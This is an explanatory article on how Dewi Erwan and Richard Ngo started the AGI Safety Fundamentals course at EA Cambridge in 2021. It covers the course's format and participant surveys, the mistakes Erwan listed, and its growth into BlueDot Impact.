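# Dewi Erwan at EA Cambridge and AGI Safety Fundamentals

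## How did a course on AGI safety begin at EA Cambridge?

Dewi Erwan leads BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on the risks of advanced technology, mainly artificial intelligence. He was previously executive director of Effective Altruism Cambridge, where he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo started AGI Safety Fundamentals in early 2021. In this online course, small groups worked through a set reading list and met weekly to discuss it. Ten people took the first round, and by 2022 the course had several hundred participants. BlueDot Impact grew out of the course.

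Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of time or money, and to act on them. Its followers compare causes as well as charities, asking how large a problem is, how much difference extra effort would make and how few people already work on it. They also try to judge an action against the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without it. Eve McCormick, a co-director of the Cambridge group, discussed ideas of this kind in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Eve McCormick on Effective Altruism*. Some followers give money, and others use the same reasoning to choose a career. Erwan pointed out in 2021 that, in most parts of the world, a person who takes up a neglected problem has no peers nearby to learn about it with.

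AI safety was a problem of that sort. The term covers technical research and governance (laws, policies and the conduct of companies) aimed at preventing advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of the worry is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. Such a system might pursue goals its makers never intended, and a good part of the Cambridge course dealt with why that could happen and what researchers might do about it.

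### Erwan's post and the group's grants

EA Cambridge was the effective altruism group in Cambridge, England. It is unclear when Erwan became its executive director. He was already discussing how to improve the local AI safety scene in November 2020, and the notes to Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) list executive director as a previous role. The group's legal body was Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC (a community interest company, a British form of company with a social purpose). Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that the company was incorporated on 30 September 2021 and took its present name in May 2024. Erwan and McCormick became directors on the day it was incorporated, according to Companies House's *People for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)*.

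The group did a good deal besides the course, partly with money from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reports a grant of $50,450 for a summer fellowship run by the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative. Ten fellows spent eight weeks researching existential risks, the dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who assessed the grant, thought the programme had gone well, based on survey data and his own rough impression of the fellows.

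A much larger grant followed within months. *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) lists $200,000 for Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC to rent an office, pay the facilitators of its courses and hire full-time staff. That was about a twelfth of all the money the fund gave out in the period, and most student groups on the same list received less than $30,000. Shlegeris singled out AGI Safety Fundamentals as the group's best past work, called it "very valuable", and described the people in charge as "energetic, enterprising, and competent". He gave no figures for the course's effect, so this is only a funder's impression. Still, it shows that by the end of 2021 the group was known for a course less than a year old.

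### The reading group and Ngo's offer

By Erwan's account, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge in November 2020 was a discussion group whose members read a paper or blog post and then met to talk about it. Erwan thought this suited some people but was a poor way to move them towards a career in the field. Regular members differed widely in what they knew, and each had large, more or less random gaps, as one might expect when people learn a subject one text at a time in no particular order.

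The meetings were worse for newcomers, who had no introduction, no other group to join, and no clear guidance on whether they needed to know machine learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from data). Keen people came and then dropped out, presumably, Erwan wrote, because they felt alienated or out of their depth. The experts also gained little, since the value of a meeting depended on who turned up. This was Erwan's observation as an organiser, and he gave no attendance figures.

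Cambridge had held similar meetings before. Talks.cam's *Engineering Safe AI* lists a weekly series at the university's engineering department in early 2019. Four successive meetings covered embedded agency, machine theory of mind, ambitious value learning and Bayesian theory of mind. According to Talks.cam's *Engineering Safe AI seminar group*, meetings consisted of a short presentation of a paper followed by discussion, and a basic understanding of machine learning was "helpful". This may or may not be the group Erwan had in mind, but it gives some idea of what a beginner could join. The topic changed every week, and none of those four meetings was an introduction to the field.

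Erwan discussed this with Ngo in November 2020. Ngo had taken a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge, as Rob Wiblin noted when introducing him in an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and had then become a research engineer at the AI laboratory DeepMind. His 2020 report, *AGI safety from first principles*, set out the case for concern step by step. He offered to put together a curriculum that would give people in Cambridge and beyond a structured introduction to AI safety.

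They first approached the leaders of local AI safety groups around the world, partly to test the curriculum and partly to train people who could lead later rounds. Ten signed up, and from January to March 2021 they met weekly for seven weeks in two cohorts, the course's word for groups of about five participants who keep the same facilitator throughout. Ngo led one cohort, and Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, led the other. Hubinger's work on how trained systems might acquire goals of their own later appeared on the reading list.

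The trial was a clever way to find teachers. AI safety was short of people who knew enough to guide a discussion, and turning participants into facilitators eased that shortage somewhat. The trial was weaker as a test of the course, because the Cambridge reading group was losing beginners, and leaders of AI safety groups are a poor stand-in for them.

One participant in the first round wrote later in 2021 that, before the course, they had never thought it possible that an AGI might have no large-scale goals. A chapter of Ngo's report, which was on the reading list, showed that this was an open question. The participant pointed out that in the latest version of the curriculum, the required readings for the week on goals all more or less assumed that an AGI would have such goals. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question and swapped in a text that addressed it.

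That exchange is typical of how the two organisers split the work. Ngo designed the curriculum and kept revising it, while Erwan ran the programme, including the much larger round that followed in the summer of 2021. Ngo himself described the arrangement this way. Later accounts tend to credit only one of them. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Filan (2022) introduced Ngo, by then a researcher at OpenAI, as the course's designer and did not mention who ran it. Bernardi (2023), in *Jamie Bernardi*, an article by one of BlueDot Impact's co-founders, says that an unnamed fellow founder, evidently Erwan, needed someone to develop "his AI safety course", and does not mention Ngo.

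### A borrowed format

EA groups' standard way of teaching the movement's general ideas was a fellowship, in which a cohort met weekly with a facilitator and followed a fixed reading list. Around this time, several organisers began to use this format for single causes. *Cause-specific fellowships*, an undated planning document by one of them, defines these as groups of about three to eight people, each with one facilitator, that meet weekly for a set period (sometimes eight weeks). They follow a curriculum set in advance, with topics that build into an overview of the field.

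The document lists eleven such projects, and Erwan's name is on three of them. One is the AGI safety course with Ngo. The other two covered effective giving and global poverty, and China and global cooperation, so Erwan was trying the same format on several subjects. About half the projects on the list were about AI, including some at Oxford, Stanford and Berkeley. The document calls for organisers to pool their feedback because nobody yet knew whether the courses were useful to the people who took them, whether they changed anyone's career or donations, or whether they suited some causes better than others.

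### Why this course and not RAISE?

An earlier project, RAISE, had tried to fill the same gap by building an online course in AI safety, with diplomas. It failed, and its founder described what happened in *RAISE post-mortem*. More than 80 people volunteered to write material, but most did not contribute consistently, so the project began paying its writers. Funding came in small amounts that never covered more than the next two months, and the founder spent nearly all their time on overheads. Production sped up once the team moved into the EA Hotel, which housed people working on such projects. Then one large AI safety organisation declined to keep funding RAISE, and the Long-Term Future Fund, another EA grant-maker, turned down an application. The funders liked the aim but thought the product was not coming together. RAISE stopped in June 2019, after about two years.

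In November 2021 the founder added a note to the post-mortem, asking why the Cambridge course was on its way to succeeding where RAISE had not. "They're simply using existing materials instead of creating their own," the founder wrote, which made the job orders of magnitude easier and let the organisers concentrate on delivery. This seemed to matter more than having more money, more time or more senior people. The founder wondered why nobody around RAISE had thought of it.

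Ngo, who is thanked in the post-mortem for helping RAISE, replied that he was puzzled too, since he had talked to the founder about the project and had not thought of it either. He said the course used existing readings because it copied the format of other EA university programmes and because he had no time to write much new material. He thought a deeper difference was that the Cambridge project started with a specific group of people who had a problem and made the smallest thing that would solve it. He had also asked himself what would have helped him most when he was starting out. In 2019, he added, he was still working out his own views on AI safety and was not ready to think about how to pass them on.

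The reading list supports the founder's account. In the early 2022 version, Ngo wrote two of the roughly thirty core readings, and the rest were other people's papers, essays, lectures and videos. But reuse may not explain the whole difference.

More than a third of those core readings date from 2020 or 2021, after RAISE had closed, so its team had less to reuse. Choosing well also takes someone who knows the field. RAISE's founder admitted to starting with little technical understanding and no co-founders or connections to funders. Some sceptics doubted RAISE because its staff did not seem to have done any alignment research (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). The Cambridge course had Ngo to pick the readings, Hubinger to help teach them and an existing organisation to handle the rest.

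### Two accounts of the origin

BlueDot Impact now describes its beginnings rather differently. The timeline in its *About us* starts in 2021 with "reading groups at the University of Cambridge" and places "our first AI safety course", with 400 participants, in 2022. According to the longer account in its profile on the job site Impactpool, a handful of people at Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety in 2021 but could not find where to start. The important ideas were scattered across the internet and there were no courses, so they began running reading groups, which evolved into the courses.

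According to Erwan's 2021 account, a reading group already existed in 2020 but needed fixing. The solution came from Ngo, a researcher who knew the field well, and group leaders from around the world were the first to use it. The course ran twice in 2021, a year before the "first" course on BlueDot Impact's timeline. Later accounts mention neither Ngo nor EA Cambridge.

Part of the difference is in wording. A cohort that meets weekly to discuss set texts is a kind of reading group, and "our first" course may mean the first that the company counts as its own, since the founders set up BlueDot Impact only in August 2022. The description of people who could not find a way in also fits one founder, Bernardi, well. He wrote that he had spent "four long years" getting to the forefront of the field before he joined Erwan's project, and that this convinced him of the need for a faster route. Erwan's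 account is more reliable on the order of events, though, because he wrote it within about a year of the conversation with Ngo, it gives names and numbers, and it agrees with Ngo's description of who did what.

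## How did Erwan run the summer 2021 course, and what did it achieve?

In late May 2021, EA Cambridge opened the second round of the course to applicants from anywhere in the world. Erwan expected about 50 people to apply, but Erwan's account of the round reports 268 applicants in one place and 258 in another. Bernardi later recalled 230 in *How educational courses help build fields*. Erwan thought lockdowns might explain some of the demand, since they made people keener on online programmes.

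Erwan accepted 168 participants, a little under two-thirds of applicants, and 28 facilitators. Most of them lived outside the UK. Almost everything known about the round comes from an account Erwan published in late 2021. The account is a self-assessment, but a frank one, with a full table of survey results and a long list of mistakes.

### Sorting people into cohorts

The advertisements went out on AI safety and EA mailing lists, among other places, so they mostly reached people who already had some interest in the subject. Bernardi wrote that most people who took the course over the years had read a book or a few blog posts about AI safety before applying.

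The organisers chose applicants who fitted the target audience, up to the number the available facilitators could take. They then ranked participants and facilitators by apparent knowledge of AI safety, machine learning skill and career stage, so that they could group people of similar background, unlike in the old Cambridge reading group.

To schedule the cohorts, the organisers split the ranked list into batches of 15 participants and added three facilitators of similar rank to each batch. Everyone in a batch marked their free hours on LettuceMeet, an online scheduling tool. Thomas Woodside, who helped Erwan with the round, had written a script to search the answers for three weekly times that each suited five participants and one facilitator. Each batch became three cohorts. Erwan had also considered sending one poll to everybody, which would have been messy, and forming the cohorts first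 and letting each find its own time, which would probably have failed because the members lived in so many time zones. Five facilitators took two cohorts each, bringing the total to 33.

Few of the facilitators were experts. By Erwan's rough categories, 11 of the 28 were at the level of a computer science undergraduate, 13 had machine learning skills but no doctorate, and four ranked higher. The 15 who answered a survey afterwards had read, on average, 68% of the core readings before the course began. To prepare facilitators, the organisers offered a guide with tips and questions for each week and a one-hour workshop, where facilitators discussed good practice and acted out a difficult discussion.

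### Seven weeks and a project

The course began in mid-July with a lecture by Ngo, who introduced machine learning to participants with little or no background in it. For the next seven weeks, each cohort met on Zoom for 90 minutes a week to discuss about two hours of reading. Participants reported spending an average of 4.8 hours a week on the course, over an hour more than the schedule required.

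The reading list began with what AGI is and how it might come about, then turned to why such a system might acquire harmful goals and how that could end in catastrophe. Later weeks covered training AI on human examples and judgements, splitting hard tasks into parts that people can check, and other lines of research, such as working out what happens inside a neural network. The last week dealt with governance. This is the order in the version that Ngo published in late 2021 for the next round. The summer version probably had the same topics in the same order, because *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, an undated adaptation of what seems to be an older Cambridge syllabus, nearly matches Ngo's version. Cohorts with a particular interest in governance replaced the last three weeks with a short governance curriculum.

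Outside the discussions, AI safety researchers gave talks and answered questions at five events, which drew about 30 people each. Erwan held two online socials, and participants could join a chat channel that paired people at random for a weekly one-to-one conversation. The organisers spent much of their time finding another cohort for anyone who had missed a session, supporting facilitators and arranging the talks.

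After the seventh week, participants could spend about ten hours over four weeks on an optional capstone project of their choice. It ended with a discussion of what people had done.

### What participants thought of it

About 120 participants, or 71%, came to at least three-quarters of the discussions, meaning six or more of the seven. This is a good result for an online course taken in people's spare time. Bernardi later put the completion rate at 75% to 80%, against about 20% for large open online courses, though he said he was giving the higher figure from memory. The comparison somewhat overstates the Cambridge course's success, because anyone can enrol in an open online course on a whim, whereas Erwan's participants had applied, been selected and agreed to meet five other people every week.

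By mid-November, 83 participants, just under half, had filled in the feedback form and given the following ratings. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers were spread.

| What participants rated | Average out of 10 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending the course | 8.51 | 1.30 |
| Their facilitator | 8.41 | 1.59 |
| Discussions | 7.80 | 2.06 |
| Speaker events | 7.76 | 1.32 |
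| Readings | 7.48 | 1.71 |
| Capstone project | 6.55 | 2.52 |
| Exercises | 5.74 | 1.98 |

The top rating was for recommending the course to a friend or colleague who wanted to learn more about AI safety, which is a fairly easy audience to recommend it to. People who stopped coming early were presumably less likely to fill in the form, so the true averages across all 168 may be lower. The differences between parts of the course are probably more informative, since the same people rated all of them. Respondents liked the facilitators and discussions more than the readings, and liked the exercises least.

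The exercises were longer questions to think about during or after the reading. Erwan thought participants saw no reason to do them because facilitators tended not to bring them up. A minority did find them very helpful.

The capstone rating of 6.55 is harder to interpret because most of the low scores came from people who had not completed a project, so it partly reflects how many people never started one. Those who did a project often said that the deadline and audience were the most useful part, even when they would have done the work anyway. Many wanted more time, a collaborator or more help from experts. One participant would have liked even a 15-minute chat about their idea before they began.

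Some participants found the readings too "philosophical" and wanted more on the machine learning systems of the day. One felt that the governance material repeated intuitions and open questions without conveying much knowledge. Another came away thinking the AI safety community was too insular. Inner and outer alignment, mesa-optimisers, and iterated amplification and debate took up a large part of the course but still confused people at the end. Outer alignment means giving an AI system a training objective that captures what its designers want, and inner alignment means getting the system to adopt that objective. A mesa-optimiser is a trained system that pursues a goal of its own, which may differ from the training objective. In iterated amplification, people use AI assistants to break up and supervise tasks too hard for them alone, and in debate, AI systems argue against each other in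 front of a human judge. This round had no survey of how well participants understood the concepts, and Erwan planned to add one.

The form also had a question about whether the course had changed how participants saw the risks of future AI. Of those who replied, 42% had become more concerned, 5% had become less concerned, 49% had not changed and 4% were unsure. Some of those who became more concerned had learned of more ways things could go wrong. Others were struck by how few people worked on the problem, or how few concrete paths to safety there seemed to be. Those who became less concerned felt they understood the subject better but had also noticed how much researchers disagreed. People who apply for a course on AGI safety tend to be worried about it already, so it is unsurprising that about half did not change.

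The group was young and mostly male. Ages ranged from 16 to 41, with a median of 24. Of those who replied, 82% were male and 18% female, about the same as among computer science graduates in the United States. Erwan pointed out that this was worse than among students accepted to study computer science at Cambridge, 24% of whom were women, and worse than in the EA movement as a whole. About 70% of respondents were white. One participant said the speaker events had made it obvious how few women worked in AI safety, and suggested inviting more women to speak.

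### Did it change anyone's career?

Erwan's main figure for the course's effect is the change in how likely participants said they were to pursue a career in AI safety. The feedback form asked how likely they were now and how likely they had been before the course. The average rose by 10.5 percentage points, from 57.5% to 68.0%, which is a relative increase of about 18%. Erwan rounded the 10.5 points to a "10% increase".

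The rise is unlikely to be due to chance. If all 83 people answered both questions and, pessimistically, each person's two answers were unrelated, the standard error (roughly how far chance alone would move the result) would be about 3.7 points. The rise is nearly three times that. It is harder to tell why people answered as they did.

Erwan sensibly asked both questions at the end, because applicants might exaggerate their interest in an AI safety career if they thought it would help them get a place. This would make any later rise look smaller than it was. *Measures of Program Effectiveness Based on Retrospective Pretest Data* (Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen, 2011) lists the same problem among the known weaknesses of asking people to rate themselves before a training programme.

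But their results cast doubt on Erwan's solution. They compared four ways of evaluating a programme, all of which asked people afterwards to recall how they had been before it. Some participants gave their "now" and "before" ratings side by side on one form, and others used two separate forms. The single form produced the most biased measures of how well the programme had worked. Erwan's two questions were on the same form, though it is unclear whether they were next to each other. Nimon and colleagues discuss several reasons why people might remember a lower starting point than they had. They may want to justify their effort, assume that a course must have changed them, or want to look as if they have improved. All of these could apply to someone who has just given two months of evenings to a course on AI safety.

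Another argument for asking afterwards is that people sometimes misjudge themselves at the start because they do not yet know what the subject involves. A participant who had never seen what AI safety researchers do could hardly estimate their chance of becoming one. In *Back to the future*, Hill (2020) accepts that this happens but warns that asking only afterwards often brings new problems and is not necessarily better. Erwan could have asked people after they had their places but before the first discussion, which would have removed most of the incentive to exaggerate without relying on memory.

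Another problem is that half the participants did not reply. If the non-respondents had not changed their minds, the average rise across all 168 participants would be about 5 points. If some had become less keen on the idea, the average would be lower.

Above all, there was no comparison group. Most participants were in their mid-twenties, an age at which people make career decisions anyway, and they had chosen to spend their summer on this subject. Some of them would have moved towards AI safety without the course. Bernardi later said of the course in general that people take it because they are already interested, so nobody can know which of their next steps it caused. That seems a little too pessimistic. Erwan turned down 90 or 100 applicants, depending on which total is right, and admitted that the decisions had been inconsistent, so some of those people must have been much like the ones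 who got in. Asking them the same questions a few months later would have given a rough comparison.

So the figure is decent evidence that respondents felt the course had made them keener on working in AI safety. It doesn't show how many of them went on to do so, or how many would have done so anyway. Because it is an average, it also obscures changes in the other direction. One participant, who had been toying with the idea for five years, became much more certain that it was not for them. That lowers the average, but learning this in a couple of months was probably a good use of that person's time.

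The facilitators were more cautious, estimating that an average of 1.5 people in their cohort, or about three in ten, were at least 80% likely to pursue a career in AI safety. This is consistent with the participants' own average of 68%, because a person at 70% would fall below the facilitators' threshold. The facilitators' estimate suggests that a large share of the group was interested but undecided.

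There is less evidence of what participants did afterwards. Erwan mentioned some who had gone on to work at machine learning laboratories, receive scholarships from large grant-makers or help build the field, but gave no numbers. In *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, Reynolds describes joining the course as a participant in 2021 and then being offered paid work as a facilitator in 2022 and 2023. The course was still recruiting teachers from among its participants, as it had in the trial round.

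### Was it worth participants' time?

Erwan also reported that participants "overwhelmingly" considered the course 2 to 10 times more valuable than what they would otherwise have done with the time. Asking for this comparison is better than asking only whether people enjoyed the course, but each participant had to imagine the alternative, decide what "valuable" meant and estimate a ratio. Someone who would otherwise have watched television was making a very different comparison from someone who would have read the same papers alone. Erwan did not say how the answers were distributed between 2 and 10. Erwan also warned that the people who replied might not represent everyone, and participants who thought the course a waste of time had probably already left.

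The participant comments that Erwan published are more helpful. Without the course, one participant would have had a bit more free time that summer and would still have read most of the texts eventually, but the course brought the best of them forward by months or years. Another would probably have spent a further year or two reading the occasional technical paper with less idea of which ones mattered. A third already intended to leave their job around January 2022 to spend more time on AI safety, and said that having a regular hour to think about it made the planning easier. The course seems to have sped up something already under way for all three. That could matter a lot in a field with few people, but it is a smaller claim than saying the course created new researchers.

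### What went wrong

Erwan's list of mistakes begins with not having a proper team. Erwan had delegated some tasks but had not given anyone lasting responsibility for the talks, socials or rescheduling, and thought a team would have prevented many of the other problems. One talk, on how research leads to real-world results, would have been most useful before people chose their projects, but Erwan kept putting off organising it and it took place near the end of the project period. Details of the capstone project came out only around week six. For the next round, due to start in January 2022, Erwan promised a team and invited readers to join it.

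The application form asked open questions, such as what people would like to learn about AI safety. Some applicants wrote a great deal and others wrote one sentence, which made comparing them slow and difficult. Erwan thought good candidates had probably been rejected because their answers were short. The new form had drop-down options and asked more explicitly about experience.

The scheduling tool, LettuceMeet, caused several problems. People in India saw only one hour of the day instead of 24, so Erwan had to collect their times with a different tool and enter them by hand. In California, the Sunday column ran from 4pm on Sunday to 4pm on Monday without clearly showing where the day changed. Because the form had dates on it, some people also thought they were giving their availability for the first week only. Erwan accepted some of the blame for not explaining this well. The planned fix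 was a custom scheduling system in Airtable, an online database tool, which would also make it easier to switch cohorts for a week. That summer, a participant who could not make a session had to message Erwan, persuade the whole cohort to move, or miss it.

Some cohorts thrived while others, as Erwan put it, "seemed to whittle away to nothing". This is perhaps the most serious item on the list, since the format was built around cohorts. Erwan suspected poor matching, uneven facilitators and the difficulty of rescheduling across time zones. People who wanted to drop out could fill in a form, but Erwan felt the organisers had been too slow to act when someone missed more than one session. In the next round, the organisers would choose and train facilitators more carefully, keep a few in reserve, and offer people in a shrinking cohort a place in another one.

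The course also had smaller problems. Only about ten people came to each social, although many participants said meeting others was one of the main benefits of the course. The free version of the tool that paired people for conversations could match only 24 of the roughly 200 people on the programme, and the paid version cost $479 a month. The course had no real ending, so Erwan hoped to close the next one with a careers fair.

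The scheduling remedy only partly worked. By some point in 2022, after a round with about 520 participants, the organisers had their own web app for collecting people's availability and a new script for forming cohorts. Forming cohorts still took about 80 hours a week for the first two or three weeks of a round, and finding substitute sessions took five to ten hours a week after that.

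## What did Erwan want the course to do, and how large should it become?

The amount of that work worth automating depended on how many people the course should teach, which Erwan had not decided by late 2021. Erwan's account of the summer round also explained the course's purpose and ended with open questions about its future.

### A route into the field

People first heard that advanced AI might be dangerous from popular books such as *Superintelligence*, or from YouTube videos, blogs, EA groups and friends. Erwan thought they then had no easy, systematic way to get from a popular introduction to current research, so those who were interested spent months or years reading random blog posts alone, trying to work out who was doing what and why. He compared this to a physicist telling everyone that quantum physics is exciting and that they should contribute to it, when no university teaches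 the subject.

This overstates the gap a little. Someone who began studying AI safety in 2017 later pointed out that two research institutes and 80,000 Hours already had public reading guides then, and said one had been very useful. But few people seem to have known about the guides, and nobody notices when a reader gives up on one. The first benefit Erwan listed for the course was accountability, meaning that people read the texts because five others expected to discuss them that week. One participant said that without a set curriculum they might have "just ambled around the internet".

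A course of about 34 hours could not do what a physics degree does, and Erwan didn't expect it to. The account lists other things the field still needed, including training in machine learning, strong local groups, more ways for people to move from reading to technical projects, and a single website for the main readings, jobs and funders. Erwan thought organisers could do much more of this without needing much time from researchers.

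The second benefit on the list was contacts. Participants could share job and funding opportunities, find collaborators and learn things that nobody writes down. Erwan also thought that meeting likeable people who took the risks seriously helped participants stop seeing the risks as "crazy sci-fi ideas". This probably helped people who had dismissed the subject because they knew nobody who took it seriously. But friendly company can also make a mistaken belief feel more reasonable, so this effect is a benefit only if the arguments are good.

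Erwan also wanted to speed up careers by showing people where the opportunities were. By August 2022, the organisers had a database of participants who had agreed to share their details. In a job advertisement that month, *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer* (Jamie B, 2022), Bernardi credited the database with three job offers. One was a research fellowship at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. The other two came from the movement-building team at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and led to one hire. Three offers is a small number for a course with several hundred participants, though Bernardi thought there were probably more that nobody had tracked.

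### Which problem should participants work on?

Erwan hoped the course would also improve the EA community's judgement about which problems matter most. Many in the movement ranked AI safety near the top, but Erwan suspected that "surprisingly few" deeply understood the problem or why others worried about it so much. The rest had presumably taken the ranking on trust. If more of them knew the arguments, they could form their own views.

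Some of those views might count against a career in AI safety. Erwan found it plausible that many participants could do more good on other problems, especially ones where progress seemed easier. There were also few jobs in the field. For the next round, Erwan wanted to tell participants plainly that AI safety would not suit all of them, and to encourage them to compare problems for themselves and "not to defer to the 'EA community consensus'". This is unusual advice from the organiser of such a course, and it conflicts somewhat with Erwan's main measure of success, which was how much more likely people had become to work in AI safety.

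Erwan was unsure how much the course helped with this. Knowing more about AI safety might not make people better at comparing it with other careers, though Erwan guessed that knowing more was generally better than knowing less.

In BlueDot Impact's *2022 ai alignment course impact*, published in 2024, Erwan describes the 2022 course as meant to explain alignment, encourage people to work on it and point them towards openings. Comparing problems is no longer among the aims. Erwan wrote this two years after the course, so it may partly reflect what BlueDot Impact wanted by then, but encouraging people to join a field still differs from helping them decide whether to join.

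### A thousand people a year or the most promising?

The largest question Erwan left open was whether to "go big", which might mean 1,000 or more people a year, or concentrate on the applicants who seemed most likely to contribute to AI safety research.

The case for selection was that good facilitators were scarce and there was little for people to do after the course. Bernardi later recalled that some people in the field had doubted the need for a course. They had learned the subject by working through the original papers and posts, and suspected that any serious person could do the same. Bernardi granted that people willing to do this might well become successful researchers, but thought a good reading list would save even them time. Others worried that a popular course would draw attention to AGI and inspire some people to build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Bernardi thought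 this worry was reasonable before ChatGPT was released in late 2022, when few people took AGI seriously. The organisers answered that most applicants wanted to work on safety, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

However, Erwan doubted that anyone could accurately pick out the most promising applicants. In the summer round, the organisers had probably turned away strong candidates for writing short answers. Erwan also wondered whether it would be good for many more people to understand the arguments, even if they never did research. Funders, civil servants and people choosing between causes could use that knowledge. Once Ngo had put together a reading list, thousands could use it at almost no extra cost, provided they were motivated enough to read alone.

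In practice, the course grew and became less selective. Erwan later reported 450 applications and 342 offers for the 2022 alignment course, an acceptance rate of about 76%, compared with a little under two-thirds in summer 2021, though the applicants may have been better. For the round that began in February 2023, the organisers said they were most excited about people well placed to do technical alignment research, such as software engineers and students of technical subjects, but expected a quarter to a half of participants to come from other backgrounds. This compromise was probably sensible, since nobody knows who will turn out to be useful.

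### Online or local?

Erwan thought local discussions were probably better at conveying ideas accurately and at building a community that would outlast the course. But most cities did not have enough interested people and good facilitators to form even one cohort. A city that did would probably have to put beginners and experts together, which the Cambridge reading group had struggled with.

The organisers planned to support both online and local versions. The application form for early 2022 had a question about meeting in person, and the organisers hoped to form local cohorts within the online programme. They also offered their guides and advice to anyone who wanted to run the course locally. In August 2022, Bernardi wanted to go further and package the software so that local groups could easily run a good version themselves. He agreed with Erwan that local versions were better for making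 connections.

Erwan also considered moving people into new cohorts halfway through, but leaned heavily against it. Each participant would get to know roughly twice as many people, but every group would have to rebuild trust and the organisers would have to redo the scheduling. Erwan was less sure whether to make the optional capstone project compulsory, because people valued the deadline but many would get little from the project. Another possibility was to pay participants who had ambitious projects.

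### Introducing the arguments or weighing them

Erwan also asked whether there should be a separate programme to weigh the arguments for and against AI safety being important, since the existing course mainly introduced the arguments in favour. Ngo described the 2022 curriculum as giving readers a high-level understanding of the alignment problem and some research directions aimed at solving it. There is a good case for teaching it this way, because people cannot criticise an argument they have not understood, seven weeks is short, and most participants had come to learn about the field. But Erwan also hoped participants would make up their own minds, which is a reason to weigh both sides.

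Participants' later comments suggest that the course did better at the first job. In May 2023, a recent participant started a discussion, *Thread* (Clifford, 2023), of what people had got out of the course. Five people who had taken it replied or gave their own reflections, and two of them raised this problem unprompted. Sarah Cheng found the course worth the time and a great way to learn about alignment, but had hoped for more on whether AI was an existential risk. There was little of that, she wrote, "so it didn't change my mind much". A participant called michel wanted more counter-arguments to the classic case for AI risk, and had heard that a group at Stanford had added some to its version. michel also thought that some weeks were too specialised for people still judging how serious the risk was. Techniques for supervising very capable AI systems, for example, matter mostly to people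 who have already decided to work on the problem.

The others were more satisfied. Clifford became much more motivated to work on making AI go well, mainly because the course made the problem more concrete, though recent events made it hard to tell how much of the change was due to the course. Lizka valued having a reason to do the readings and the chance to say things wrongly and be corrected, but warned that the course might begin abruptly for people who didn't already know the overall argument for existential risk. Lizka also worried that some of the approaches it covered were out of date. Even michel had become better at telling when prominent people disagreed.

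Five people on an EA forum are not a representative sample. They are probably more sympathetic to the subject than most, which if anything makes the request for counter-arguments more significant. Erwan replied briefly in Clifford's thread, thanking everyone and saying the team was working hard to improve the course, but he did not address that request.

A much harsher critic, who had also taken the course, complained in another online discussion that their cohort had ended with more questions than answers. According to the critic, some members then tried to get jobs or funding in AI safety without learning more about AI or clearing up their confusion. The critic also compared belief in AI risk to a religion. Another former participant said this was nothing like the course they had taken. When someone asked for the best arguments against AI risk, the critic told them to look for themselves.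 That was unhelpful, but it shows why a course might collect those arguments, since newcomers have no easy way to find the good ones.

The separate programme Erwan had in mind may have been more than was needed. One week of strong objections, with replies, would have given Cheng and michel much of what they wanted. Ngo had already revised the week on goals for a similar reason.

### Growth in 2022

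Bernardi's August 2022 advertisement shows most clearly how fast the course was growing. He put the first three rounds at 15, 230 and 520 participants. These numbers are higher than Erwan's.

| Round | Bernardi's count | Erwan's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 15 | 10 participants |
| Summer 2021 | 230 | 168 participants and 28 facilitators |
| Early 2022 | 520 | 342 offers, alignment course only |

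Counting facilitators as participants would raise Erwan's first two figures to 12 and 196, which is still too low. The 2022 gap is easier to explain because that round also had a governance track, which could account for most of the other 178 people. On either count, the course at least roughly doubled in size between summer 2021 and early 2022.

Another 650 people registered interest in the next round before the organisers advertised it in the usual places. Bernardi added that the same number had eventually applied to "round 2". Erwan counted fewer than 270 applications for the second round, so Bernardi may have meant the third.

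He was looking for a contractor to improve the software, at $50 an hour. The organisers used a database, a script that grouped people of similar background, and another that divided about 50 people at a time into cohorts of about six with one facilitator each. They still spent 80 hours a week on grouping, or 160 to 240 hours per round, which is roughly 20 to 30 minutes for each of the 520 participants. Bernardi called the infrastructure a major reason they could not run the course more often. He wanted to handle 500 or more people at a time with little extra work.

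Erwan later described a second obstacle that software could not remove, the difficulty of finding enough good facilitators. In 2022 the organisers sent last-minute messages to people they knew, asking for volunteers or recommendations. At six to a cohort, 520 participants would need about 87 cohorts, compared with 33 the summer before. Assessing applications took two people two weeks, and running the course took one person three months full-time. The cost was about £440 per student.

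Growth also made it harder to tell how the course was going. Erwan had at least an attendance figure for the summer 2021 round, but admitted in a 2024 review that in 2022 the organisers had "no idea" whether people did the readings or who came to each session, because most facilitators ignored the attendance form.

Bernardi expected the new software to support more than 5,000 people over the next one to five years. His estimate assumed two programmes, AGI safety and a similar course on alternative proteins (substitutes for meat and other animal products), each running 2.5 times a year with 200 people:

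2 × 2.5 × 200 = 1,000 people a year

At that rate it would take the full five years to reach 5,000. Reaching it in one year would take ten programmes of the same size, and Bernardi expected to add about ten more in the coming years. He called the estimate conservative, which is fair for class sizes, since the latest rounds of the two courses had 520 and 400 participants. Running each course 2.5 times a year was more ambitious. The next AGI safety round seems to have been the one that began in February 2023, about a year after the last.

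The projection also covers both programmes together. Under it, the AGI safety course would have taught 500 people a year, about as many as it had just taught in a single round and half the number Erwan had suggested in 2021. BlueDot Impact says it trained 900 people across its courses in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, so Bernardi's projection was close for the first year and far too low for the second.

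Erwan talked about growth in the Hear This Idea interview, released on 30 November 2022. The episode's outline lists setting up BlueDot Impact, scaling pilot programmes, talent gaps in the EA community, more strategic goal-setting, and advice on careers and leadership, but not his views on these topics.

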